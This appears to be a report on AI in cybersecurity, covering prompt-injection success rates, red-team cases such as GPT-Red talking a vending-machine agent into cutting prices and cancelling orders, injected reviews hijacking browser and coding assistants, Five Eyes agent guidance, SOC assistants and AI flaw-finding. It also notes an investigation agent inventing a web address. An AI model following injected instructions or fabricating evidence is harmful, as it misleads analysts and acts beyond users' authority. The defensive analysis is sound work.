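Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others and a failed attack often fails again. In November 2025, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Assuming independence can therefore overstate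 the danger from repeated attacks on one target. But an attacker who emails the assistants of 10,000 companies, with an average success rate of 1%, can expect about 100 victims whether or not the attempts are independent.

Safeguards around the model can reduce the rate much further. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate for Opus 5 was 3.7% for the model alone and zero across 129 scenarios with safeguards. One safeguard scans incoming content for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. The Opus 5 result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are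 too few to show that the risk is gone. If they were a random sample of real situations, zero successful attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%.

A public challenge to hack an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar result, with 6,000 failed attempts. Willison (2026) accepts that the way developers train their models has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against any deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. This advice is sensible because a public contest may not attract the attackers a company most needs to stop.

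### Two cases in deployed assistants

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in one of its offices. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red got Vendy to cut its prices, offer a product worth over $100 for 50 cents and cancel someone else's order. Vendy was a confused deputy because it had authority over prices and orders that its customers lacked. Ordinary code could have prevented much of this by setting a minimum price and letting customers cancel only their own orders. TechRepublic similarly recommends that application code check every tool call against what the logged-in user is allowed to do.

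Choi and colleagues tested falsified data on widely used products. Text that an attacker could post on a website, such as a product review, made browser assistants from Anthropic and Google click where the attacker chose. Coding assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran an attacker's commands because they treated a stranger's comment as one from a software project's maintainer. All three companies acknowledged the reports. Because researchers carried out these attacks as tests, the results show that deployed products were vulnerable but don't measure how often criminals attack them.

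### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance for organisations that build or use agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats prompt injection as one of many ways an agent can go wrong, and divides the risks into five kinds. The table summarises its examples.

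| Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool it uses can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so it keeps trusting a component that an attacker has since taken over |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them because its permissions allow it |
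| Structural | Agents that depend on one another pass on false outputs until the whole system fails |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs don't show which one caused it |

The agencies advise giving each agent the minimum access its task requires and replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job ends. The system should check permissions at every request instead of once at start-up, and agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. People, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need human approval.

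The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a register, and refusing access to any agent or key not in the register. If agents share a key, anyone who steals it can impersonate any of them, and the logs won't show which agent acted.

Deployment should start with limited access and low-risk tasks. The organisation can then give the agent more independence as evidence accumulates that it is reliable, and withdraw that independence after failures. For example, the company's mail assistant might first summarise internal mail, then draft replies for staff to send, and only later send routine replies by itself.

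Most of these precautions are good security practice, and they limit the damage from an injection even when the model follows the injected instructions. They also make sense for security assistants that read logs containing text written by attackers.

The agencies' advice that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" seems too strict. Taken literally, it would rule out an assistant in almost any company mailbox, since most contain something confidential. Yet the agencies begin the same document by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they give those operators no clear test for which uses to stop. A company could reasonably allow somewhat more if it designs its agents so that untrusted text cannot determine their actions, and if it also controls where sensitive data can go.

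Other parts of the guidance are too weak. The agencies want LLM agents to consider how trustworthy each data source is when making decisions. But an LLM can't reliably tell trusted text from untrusted text, as David C of the NCSC, one of the agencies behind the guidance, had argued five months earlier. The agencies also suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy, but an attacker may be able to fool that agent too. These measures are useful as extra layers of protection, but the guidance lists them alongside firm limits on access without saying which a company should rely on.

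Human approval is a stronger control, but it works only if people read what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. A company would therefore do better to require approval for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, than for every step the agent takes.

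## AI in the security operations centre

A security operations centre can use AI to detect suspicious events, rank the resulting alerts, help analysts investigate them, or respond to attacks without waiting for approval. These four uses need different inputs, and their mistakes have different consequences, though product descriptions often don't distinguish between them.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What an error costs |
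|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Every logged event, often millions a day | An alert, or nothing | A false alarm takes an analyst's time; a missed attack continues unseen |
| Ranking | The day's alerts | An ordered queue | A real attack waits, perhaps until nobody reads it |
| Investigation | One alert and the logs around it | A report with a suggested verdict | The analyst closes a real attack or pursues a harmless event |
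| Response | A verdict | A locked account or a disconnected machine | Legitimate work stops |

LLMs suit some of these uses much better than others. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations. Most valued LLMs for writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection. One security chief said their organisation generates millions of logs a day, far too many to feed to an LLM. It therefore makes sense to leave detection mostly to rules and small, fast models, and to use an LLM once these have reduced the logs to a manageable number of alerts.

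### Known patterns and unusual behaviour

Some detectors compare events with descriptions of earlier attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or 20 failed logins followed by a successful one. An analyst can see at once why such a detector raised an alert, but it misses any attack that nobody has described yet.

Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour. Suppose an employee downloads an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 15. A detector that flags anything more than three standard deviations above average raises an alert at 86 files. An intruder who downloads 400 files from that account would trigger it, even if they got in using a method nobody had seen before. But if downloads follow a normal distribution, an innocent employee also triggers an alert about one day in 740. A company with 10,000 such employees would get 13 or 14 false alarms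 a day from this measurement alone, and probably more in practice, because real behaviour usually has more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts.

Unusual behaviour is often harmless. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about an LLM that kept flagging routine backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. A patient intruder can also evade an anomaly detector by taking 50 files a day.

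Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning was so rare in working intrusion detection systems when it had succeeded in areas such as product recommendations. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Errors also have far more serious consequences in security than in product recommendations. Harmless network traffic varies enormously, and an alert that only marks traffic as unusual leaves the analyst to work out what it means. Attackers also adapt, and researchers had little realistic data to test their detectors on.

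A Stanford lecture lists their remedies, which include narrowing a system's scope, classifying known kinds of event instead of looking for outliers, and giving analysts information that speeds up their checks. The toy mail filter follows this advice fairly well because it performs one task and learns from labelled examples of both fraudulent and legitimate mail.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company logs a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so about 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if b is the share of events that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

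The table keeps detection at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Perfect detection would catch only one more malicious event every ten days, so it would hardly help. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for intrusion detectors and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits their performance. The paper compared the problem to a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which surprises most people because they overlook how rare the disease is.

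If each alert took ten minutes, the company's 1,010 daily alerts would occupy 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. *MITRE-SAGE* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Cisco, which sells security products, in which 59% of organisations said they struggled with too many alerts and 55% with too many false positives.

A SOC can improve these odds by combining evidence, as with the rule that links a foreign login to a burst of downloads. Ranking leaves the number of false alarms unchanged, but if it puts all ten real alarms among the top 100, the company can find them with two analysts instead of 21. The danger is that analysts stop reading after the first 100 and miss real alarms ranked lower.

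*Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a 2021 review by Micah Musser and Ashton Garriott for CSET, predicted that machine learning would bring defenders incremental advances in detecting and triaging attacks, often by elaborating on old methods, but would not transform the industry without further breakthroughs. This still seems right about detection, because LLMs don't change the base-rate arithmetic, but it is now too cautious about investigation. The models of 2021 mostly produced a score, whereas an LLM can explain an unfamiliar command, write a query for the log database and use the result to decide what to look up next.

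### How an assistant works through one alert

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an LLM agent they built while two of them worked as analysts in a large university's SOC. When the agent receives an alert that a machine on the network has contacted a suspicious internet address, it first gathers context. It retrieves the full ticket and checks the outside address with services that track malicious ones. It then queries the SIEM to find which internal address made the connection, looks up which device was using that address at the time, and finds the device's owner in a register. An analyst doing this by hand spends much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

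The results suggest a hypothesis, for instance that a program on the device is stealing passwords. The agent can check this by searching the logs for an unfamiliar program that started just before the connection. After each result, it either chooses another query or drafts a report with an assessment, a recommendation and the evidence. The analyst can question the draft, ask for more work or rewrite it. The agent can only read data, because it has a fixed list of functions for looking things up and none for locking an account or closing a ticket.

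An AI agent investigating an alert can go wrong when a query returns nothing. The attack may not have happened, but the agent may also have searched the wrong hour, misspelled a machine's name or looked in a log that doesn't record such events. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five LLM approaches on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them real attacks. Depending on the approach, agents got at least one empty result in 97 to 208 of the attack investigations, and they often dismissed attacks when they had retrieved no records. A redesigned agent got empty results in only ten attack investigations. It missed seven attacks, including four of those ten.

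### What analysts use it for, and how much time it saves

The best record of everyday AI use comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. About 31% concerned computer commands, typically asking what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 others sent few.

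CSIRO, the Australian research agency where most of the team worked, took this to mean that analysts prefer evidence and context to recommendations. That may be true, but the analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it had no access to eSentire's systems or logs and the company had told them not to share sensitive data. The study also didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or saved time.

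Banstola and colleagues roughly measured time in a trial where six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. The three who handled 100 of them reported time savings of around 30 to 50%. One took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket and remembered taking 15 without the agent. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes and remembered taking 8 for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, which doesn't clearly show any saving. The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the work involved, while the manual times are only estimates. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent. This is the strongest independent field evidence from 2026, but it is an observational study of one SOC by the people who built the tool, and it can't establish the size of the saving.

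Its findings about trust are more informative. Analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of tickets. Most disagreements arose because the agent labelled an alert uncertain when the analyst reached a definite verdict. Of 40 alerts that it labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those came from one rule about a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students on their network commonly use this service, which was information the agent lacked. Analysts hardly used the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which let them check a claim without repeating the search.

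Microsoft has published more figures than anyone else, but they are about its own product, Security Copilot. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, reports the company's first randomised trial, which gave outside participants four tasks, such as summarising an incident and analysing a script. The tool cut completion time by 23%, according to a later Microsoft paper. Microsoft says that experienced analysts who used it included 49% more facts in their incident summaries.

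*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that didn't, using 95,522 real incidents. From the third month, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to the others, a result that only just met the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference in the first two months was not significant. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation might adopt Copilot because its security budget had grown, in which case extra staff or training could explain some of the improvement. They also say that the organisations that bought Copilot were probably those with the most to gain.

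*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial by Microsoft of an agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. In the trial, 167 outside analysts judged 25 emails each. Bono calculated that the agent let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of this gain came from sparing them the emails that the agent had classified as harmless, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

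The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, which was true on the trial's original 93 emails, only 11 of them malicious. On Microsoft's larger internal samples, the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails, and about 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. With that accuracy, and if one in five reported emails is malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times, which would still be very useful. Microsoft (2026) has since promoted the results as coming from "independent randomized controlled studies", although Bono works for Microsoft.

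Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), another randomised study, also found gains. Analysts using a product from Dropzone AI investigated simulated alerts 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurately. The study had 148 participants, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Dropzone AI supported the project as a member of the Alliance, but the Alliance said the company hadn't influenced the findings. Together, these studies make it likely that assistants save time on routine work. They are much weaker evidence that analysts miss fewer intrusions, because real intrusions are rare and no one knows how many a SOC has overlooked.

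### Benchmarks

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can interpret records of what malware did in an isolated environment and draw conclusions from reports about attackers. The model gets full marks only for choosing all the correct options and no others (*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, 2025). Some malware questions come with up to 128,000 tokens of records, too much for many small models that a SOC could run on its own computers.

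*ExCyTIn-Bench* is closer to an investigation. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a company's cloud systems and collected the logs in 57 database tables. From these logs they generated 7,542 questions, each of which starts from one piece of evidence and asks for another connected to it. An agent has to write its own database queries to find the answer.

In the first ExCyTIn-Bench results, in July 2025, the best model scored only 0.368 out of 1, and no model came close to full marks on CyberSOCEval that September. Those models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of December 2026 can do.

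More recent tests of complete agents have produced much better results. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The paper's general estimates are that experienced analysts typically catch 85 to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms, but no analysts worked through the same cases. The redesigned agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* caught 218 of the 225 attacks in its test, or 97%.

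About 60% of the alerts in SIR-Bench were real attacks, compared with 1% at the company in the base-rate example. If the agent performed equally well on that company's 1,010 daily alarms, it would close about 730 and leave about 276 for people, including nearly ten real attacks. The company would need about six analysts instead of 21, but the agent would dismiss a real attack every three or four days. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many attacks tired analysts miss when they face the full queue. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do for defenders.

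### When to act without waiting for a person

When an alert suggests that an intruder controls a machine, the system can disconnect the machine immediately or wait for an analyst. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the loss a real intruder would cause during the wait, and K the loss from disconnecting the machine unnecessarily. The average loss is pL from waiting and (1 − p)K from disconnecting immediately, so disconnecting immediately is better when p is greater than K / (K + L). The calculation leaves out the disruption from disconnecting a machine during a real attack, because an analyst would disconnect it anyway.

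For an employee's laptop, a needless disconnection might cost $200 in lost work (K), while leaving a real intruder connected might cost $20,000 (L) because the intruder could spread to other machines. Disconnecting the laptop is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that the attack is real. For a hospital server that holds medication records, a needless disconnection could delay treatment and harm patients. If K is $2 million and L is $500,000, the system should be more than 80% sure that the attack is real before it disconnects the server without human approval.

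Only about 1% of the raw alarms in the base-rate example are real. A company that disconnected a laptop at every alarm would lose about $200,000 a day to interruptions and prevent $198,000 of damage, so it needs slightly better evidence than one alarm before disconnecting a laptop, and far better evidence before disconnecting the hospital server.

The answer also depends on how long the wait is. If nobody is on duty overnight and an intruder could do $8 million of damage by morning, the threshold for the hospital server drops from 80% to 20%. The hospital could instead hire a night analyst or choose a milder response. For example, blocking the server's internet connection might stop an intruder from controlling it but still let doctors use it. If that reduces K to $50,000 and still prevents $500,000 of damage, the threshold is about 9%.

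SOC staff reason in much the same way. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account is "not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day, and that acting late is the greater risk. A manager, by contrast, worried that an LLM might isolate a critical server. Both are right about their own examples. Automation is easiest to justify for urgent actions that do little harm if wrong and are quick to reverse, and hardest for actions on systems on which people's safety depends.

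Requiring human approval delays the response and can also let attacks through, because people sometimes dismiss real ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated a SOC whose analysts recognised 90% of the attacks they reviewed. When they had time to review every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell from 97.1% to 88.5%. The drop in detection follows directly from the assumption about the analysts, so it isn't evidence about real ones. The simulation still illustrates why a hospital might want a person to approve every server disconnection but not every account lock.

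Attackers can also exploit automation by faking signs of an intrusion on a server so that the defenders' own tools disconnect it. A hospital, for example, can limit this risk by listing machines that no automated action may touch and capping automated actions per hour. GAO's policy options include human authorisation for consequential actions and predictable fallback tools.

### Overreliance, lost skills and false evidence

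Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated overreliance the greatest risk of using LLMs. They blamed time pressure, fatigue and habit, and a few admitted they didn't always check the output. Bono's trial measured the effect of overreliance by deliberately giving some analysts wrong verdicts. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. When it labelled a harmless email malicious, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

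Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails that the agent considers harmless, since they tend to agree with it, and that a company should close those emails automatically. But his own figures suggest that this review would help if the agent catches only 80% of malicious emails. Automatic closing would then miss about 30% of malicious emails, including some that the agent flags but analysts wrongly clear. If analysts reviewed every email, they would miss about 19%, even with their bias towards agreeing with the agent. The time saved by automatic closing may still justify the reduced protection.

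Banstola and colleagues' findings are more reassuring because their analysts often overruled the agent, though nearly all of those corrections were towards a less serious verdict. The study's counts imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may well have all been right, but nobody checked them independently, and Bono's analysts found false reassurance hard to spot. Hiding the agent's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own would probably help, though it would reduce the time saved.

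The evidence for loss of skill is much weaker and is mostly predictions. One analyst feared that SOCs would produce a generation of analysts unable to work without LLMs. Within four months of getting the university's agent, one of its heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The same user said the agent left more time to study each ticket in depth, and one company in the interviews uses an LLM to train new staff and test their skills. LLMs could therefore both erode skills and build them. Junior analysts traditionally learn on the simple tickets that an agent handles best, so a SOC should have them work some of these unaided and compare their results over time.

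Invented findings seem to be rare, but they are hard to notice. In the 108 tickets, the researchers found one fabrication, a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered it only by asking where it had come from, so there may have been others that nobody questioned. Ordinary software could catch this kind of error by checking that every address in a report also appears in the evidence. A similar check would miss another error in the study, in which the agent reported that a computer was infected with malware, because the malware's name did appear in the alert, though only as background information.

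Attackers can add false evidence to logs, which record text that outsiders choose, such as the username in a failed login or the subject line of an email. Several interviewees raised prompt injection without being asked. Giving the agent read-only tools stops a planted instruction from changing any system, but an intruder may only need the agent to judge an alert harmless. The risk is greatest where the SOC closes such alerts automatically, because no one will read them.

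A SOC can reduce this risk by sending certain alerts, such as any that involve an administrator's account, to a person whatever the agent concludes. Checking a random sample of closed alerts is much less effective because real attacks are rare among them. If the agent closes 730 alerts a day and wrongly dismisses an attack every three or four days, analysts who recheck 5% of its decisions will come across a missed attack about once every ten weeks.

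## AI that finds and repairs software flaws

Repairing software flaws closes some of the ways into a network, while a security operations center (SOC) deals with attackers who may already be inside. Repair work has six steps, and AI has sped up some of them far more than others. Most of the later steps depend on a program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, who are often volunteers.

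| Step | What it involves | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Noticing that some code might misbehave | Increasingly AI and other automated tools |
| Confirming | Making the flaw occur on demand | AI writes a test; people often check it |
| Judging severity | Estimating who could exploit the flaw and what they would gain | AI suggests a rating; maintainers often lower it |
| Writing a patch | Changing the code to remove the flaw | AI drafts; programmers often revise |
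| Testing | Checking that the patch works and breaks nothing else | Software runs the tests; people look for what the tests miss |
| Installing | Getting the new version onto every affected machine | Automatic for some products; administrators for many servers |

### Reading code and running it

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A good fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and alters them to make more inputs. Programmers usually add checks called sanitizers, which stop the program as soon as it misuses memory, because many such errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

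Fuzzing produces solid proof of a flaw, but it can be slow to find an input that must contain a specific value. For example, a program that opens email attachments might continue reading a file only if it contains a particular four-byte value. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or five days at 10,000 a second. An LLM can read the value in the source code and write a short script that produces a valid file. It can also identify a possible missing length check in the code that follows. Because the LLM may be wrong about the missing check, the AI system runs the program on the file to see whether it crashes.

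*SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) examined seven systems built for a US government competition. Five gave a fuzzer the LLM's inputs, including those that had failed to cause a crash, in the hope that small changes to a nearly successful input would cause one. Three also showed the LLM which code the fuzzer had reached.

Once a system has an input that triggers the flaw, it prompts an LLM for a patch and rebuilds the program with it. It then checks that the input no longer causes a crash and, usually, that the project's tests still pass. If a check fails, the system sends the error messages to the LLM and requests another patch.

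### A flaw in curl, from report to release

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and much other software includes it. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious flaw in curl. She had found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code. Stenberg, who leads the curl project, describes what followed in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

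The report came with a complete test environment that reproduced the problem, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours. A malicious server could have run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The team rated the flaw "high" instead of "critical" because an attack required several unlikely conditions at once and would most likely just crash curl.

The team then shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six, but went no faster because rushing might have introduced new mistakes. Stenberg (2026) announced the release a week ahead without giving details, and the new version, which came out on 14 October, also fixed 21 lesser flaws. AI had done much of the work of finding flaws, but the four weeks from report to release depended mostly on people. Users of products that contain curl then had to wait for the makers' updates.

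### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang and colleagues examined the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. They modelled most of these on old flaws but wrote them by hand, so that an LLM couldn't rely on answers in its training data. In some tasks a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and in others it was in a recent change to the code. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two. Teams earned less for late submissions and lost points for inaccurate ones.

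Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA says the teams patched 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of the flaws planted and 80% of those found. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of them patched.

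*AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by Trail of Bits, the company that came second, shows that DARPA's figure of $152 per task is the cost of one success of any kind, including a proof, a patch or a correct assessment of somebody else's report, so it is not the price of a repair. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Only 63 flaws were planted, so the count presumably includes repeats. Dividing the spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each. This overstates what one system would cost, since seven teams worked on the same flaws, but it is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

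The final was also a weaker test of AI than its headline results suggest. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java). The teams found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone missed, mostly in tasks that identified the changed code. Reliability largely decided the ranking, because several systems broke down partway through.

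Patches that pass every test can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI patching tools proof of each flaw and had experts read the patches they produced. Of 110 patches that passed all the automatic checks, 46 were wrong. Some only suppressed the crash, and one made an image library produce incorrect colours at the edges of pictures. The two highest-scoring teams did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. These tools used models from 2025, so newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes, but a project that installed patches just because they passed its tests would still be taking a risk.

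After the final, DARPA paid teams to work with the maintainers of real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Glasswing and its rivals

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that run or maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Outsiders can check little of the partners' total. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

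Through its Patch the Planet programme, OpenAI gives outside researchers its models to search open-source software for flaws. Google has long run OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects and which DARPA's final used as its foundation. Google DeepMind's CodeMender also writes patches, and had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by the time it was announced in October 2025. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, uses both Gemini and OpenAI's models, so the programmes overlap.

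### Has finding outrun fixing?

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes running totals. The table gives the totals for 2 November 2026 from its dashboard (Anthropic (2026)).

| Count | Findings | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Suspected flaws that outside security firms examined |
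| Confirmed | 6,009 | Flaws those firms judged real, including ones already known |
| Reported | 5,087 | Flaws sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers released a fix, whether or not users installed it |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the critical review that most news coverage cited, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list that shows the status of 7,349 findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard and pointed out that the dashboard's 629 includes the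 217.

The ledger and the dashboard give different pictures of how quickly flaws are being fixed. VulnCheck noted that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so fixing had not stalled. VulnCheck also took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate there as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen observes, which may explain its sharp tone.

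The basic complaint still holds after these corrections. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. That is twice the share in May, when Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Many of the newer reports were probably less than two months old, and Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes details. Reporting was also slow, since outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report the rest.

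Anthropic's advertised accuracy of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged real, and they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The figure does not measure severity. In May, the reviewers agreed that the flaw was serious in only 62% of the cases Mythos Preview had rated high or critical.

The CVE catalogue's growth past 100,000 entries for 2026 can't settle the question, because the catalogue counts disclosures, not fixes. Clubic reported in November that VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Because the total has doubled, a steady share still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, 100,000 entries would include about 1,400, against roughly 670 in the whole of 2025. The figure also leaves out undetected exploitation, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

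VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, and argued that the danger had been exaggerated. The number would also be low if dangerous flaws had been found and fixed before attackers noticed them.

Microsoft's record is the best evidence that fixing flaws can keep up with finding them. The company fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. That figure doesn't show how many customers installed the fixes, or how many flaws Microsoft had found and not yet fixed. Fixing has fallen behind mainly in projects that rely on volunteers, because most open-source projects can't assign paid engineers to their code as Microsoft and Mozilla can.

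### What maintainers receive

Curl's experience shows how quickly the problem has changed. The project closed its bug bounty, which paid for reports of flaws, because of worthless AI-written submissions. After it returned to a reporting platform in March 2026, the number of reports doubled again, but about 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to a summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By May, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. Stenberg said their quality was "way higher than ever before", but that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours (quoted in Willison, 2026).

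Even a good vulnerability report can take more work to handle than it is worth. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities at once, after the project had asked to join the service. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

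These results conflict less with Anthropic's 94.2% than they seem to, because about 91% of the reports to curl identified a real problem. The disagreement was over whether those problems mattered to security. Many involved combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, so a stricter severity cut-off before sending would have spared the team most of the work.

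Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, which Stenberg accepts because the alternative is to exhaust the maintainers.

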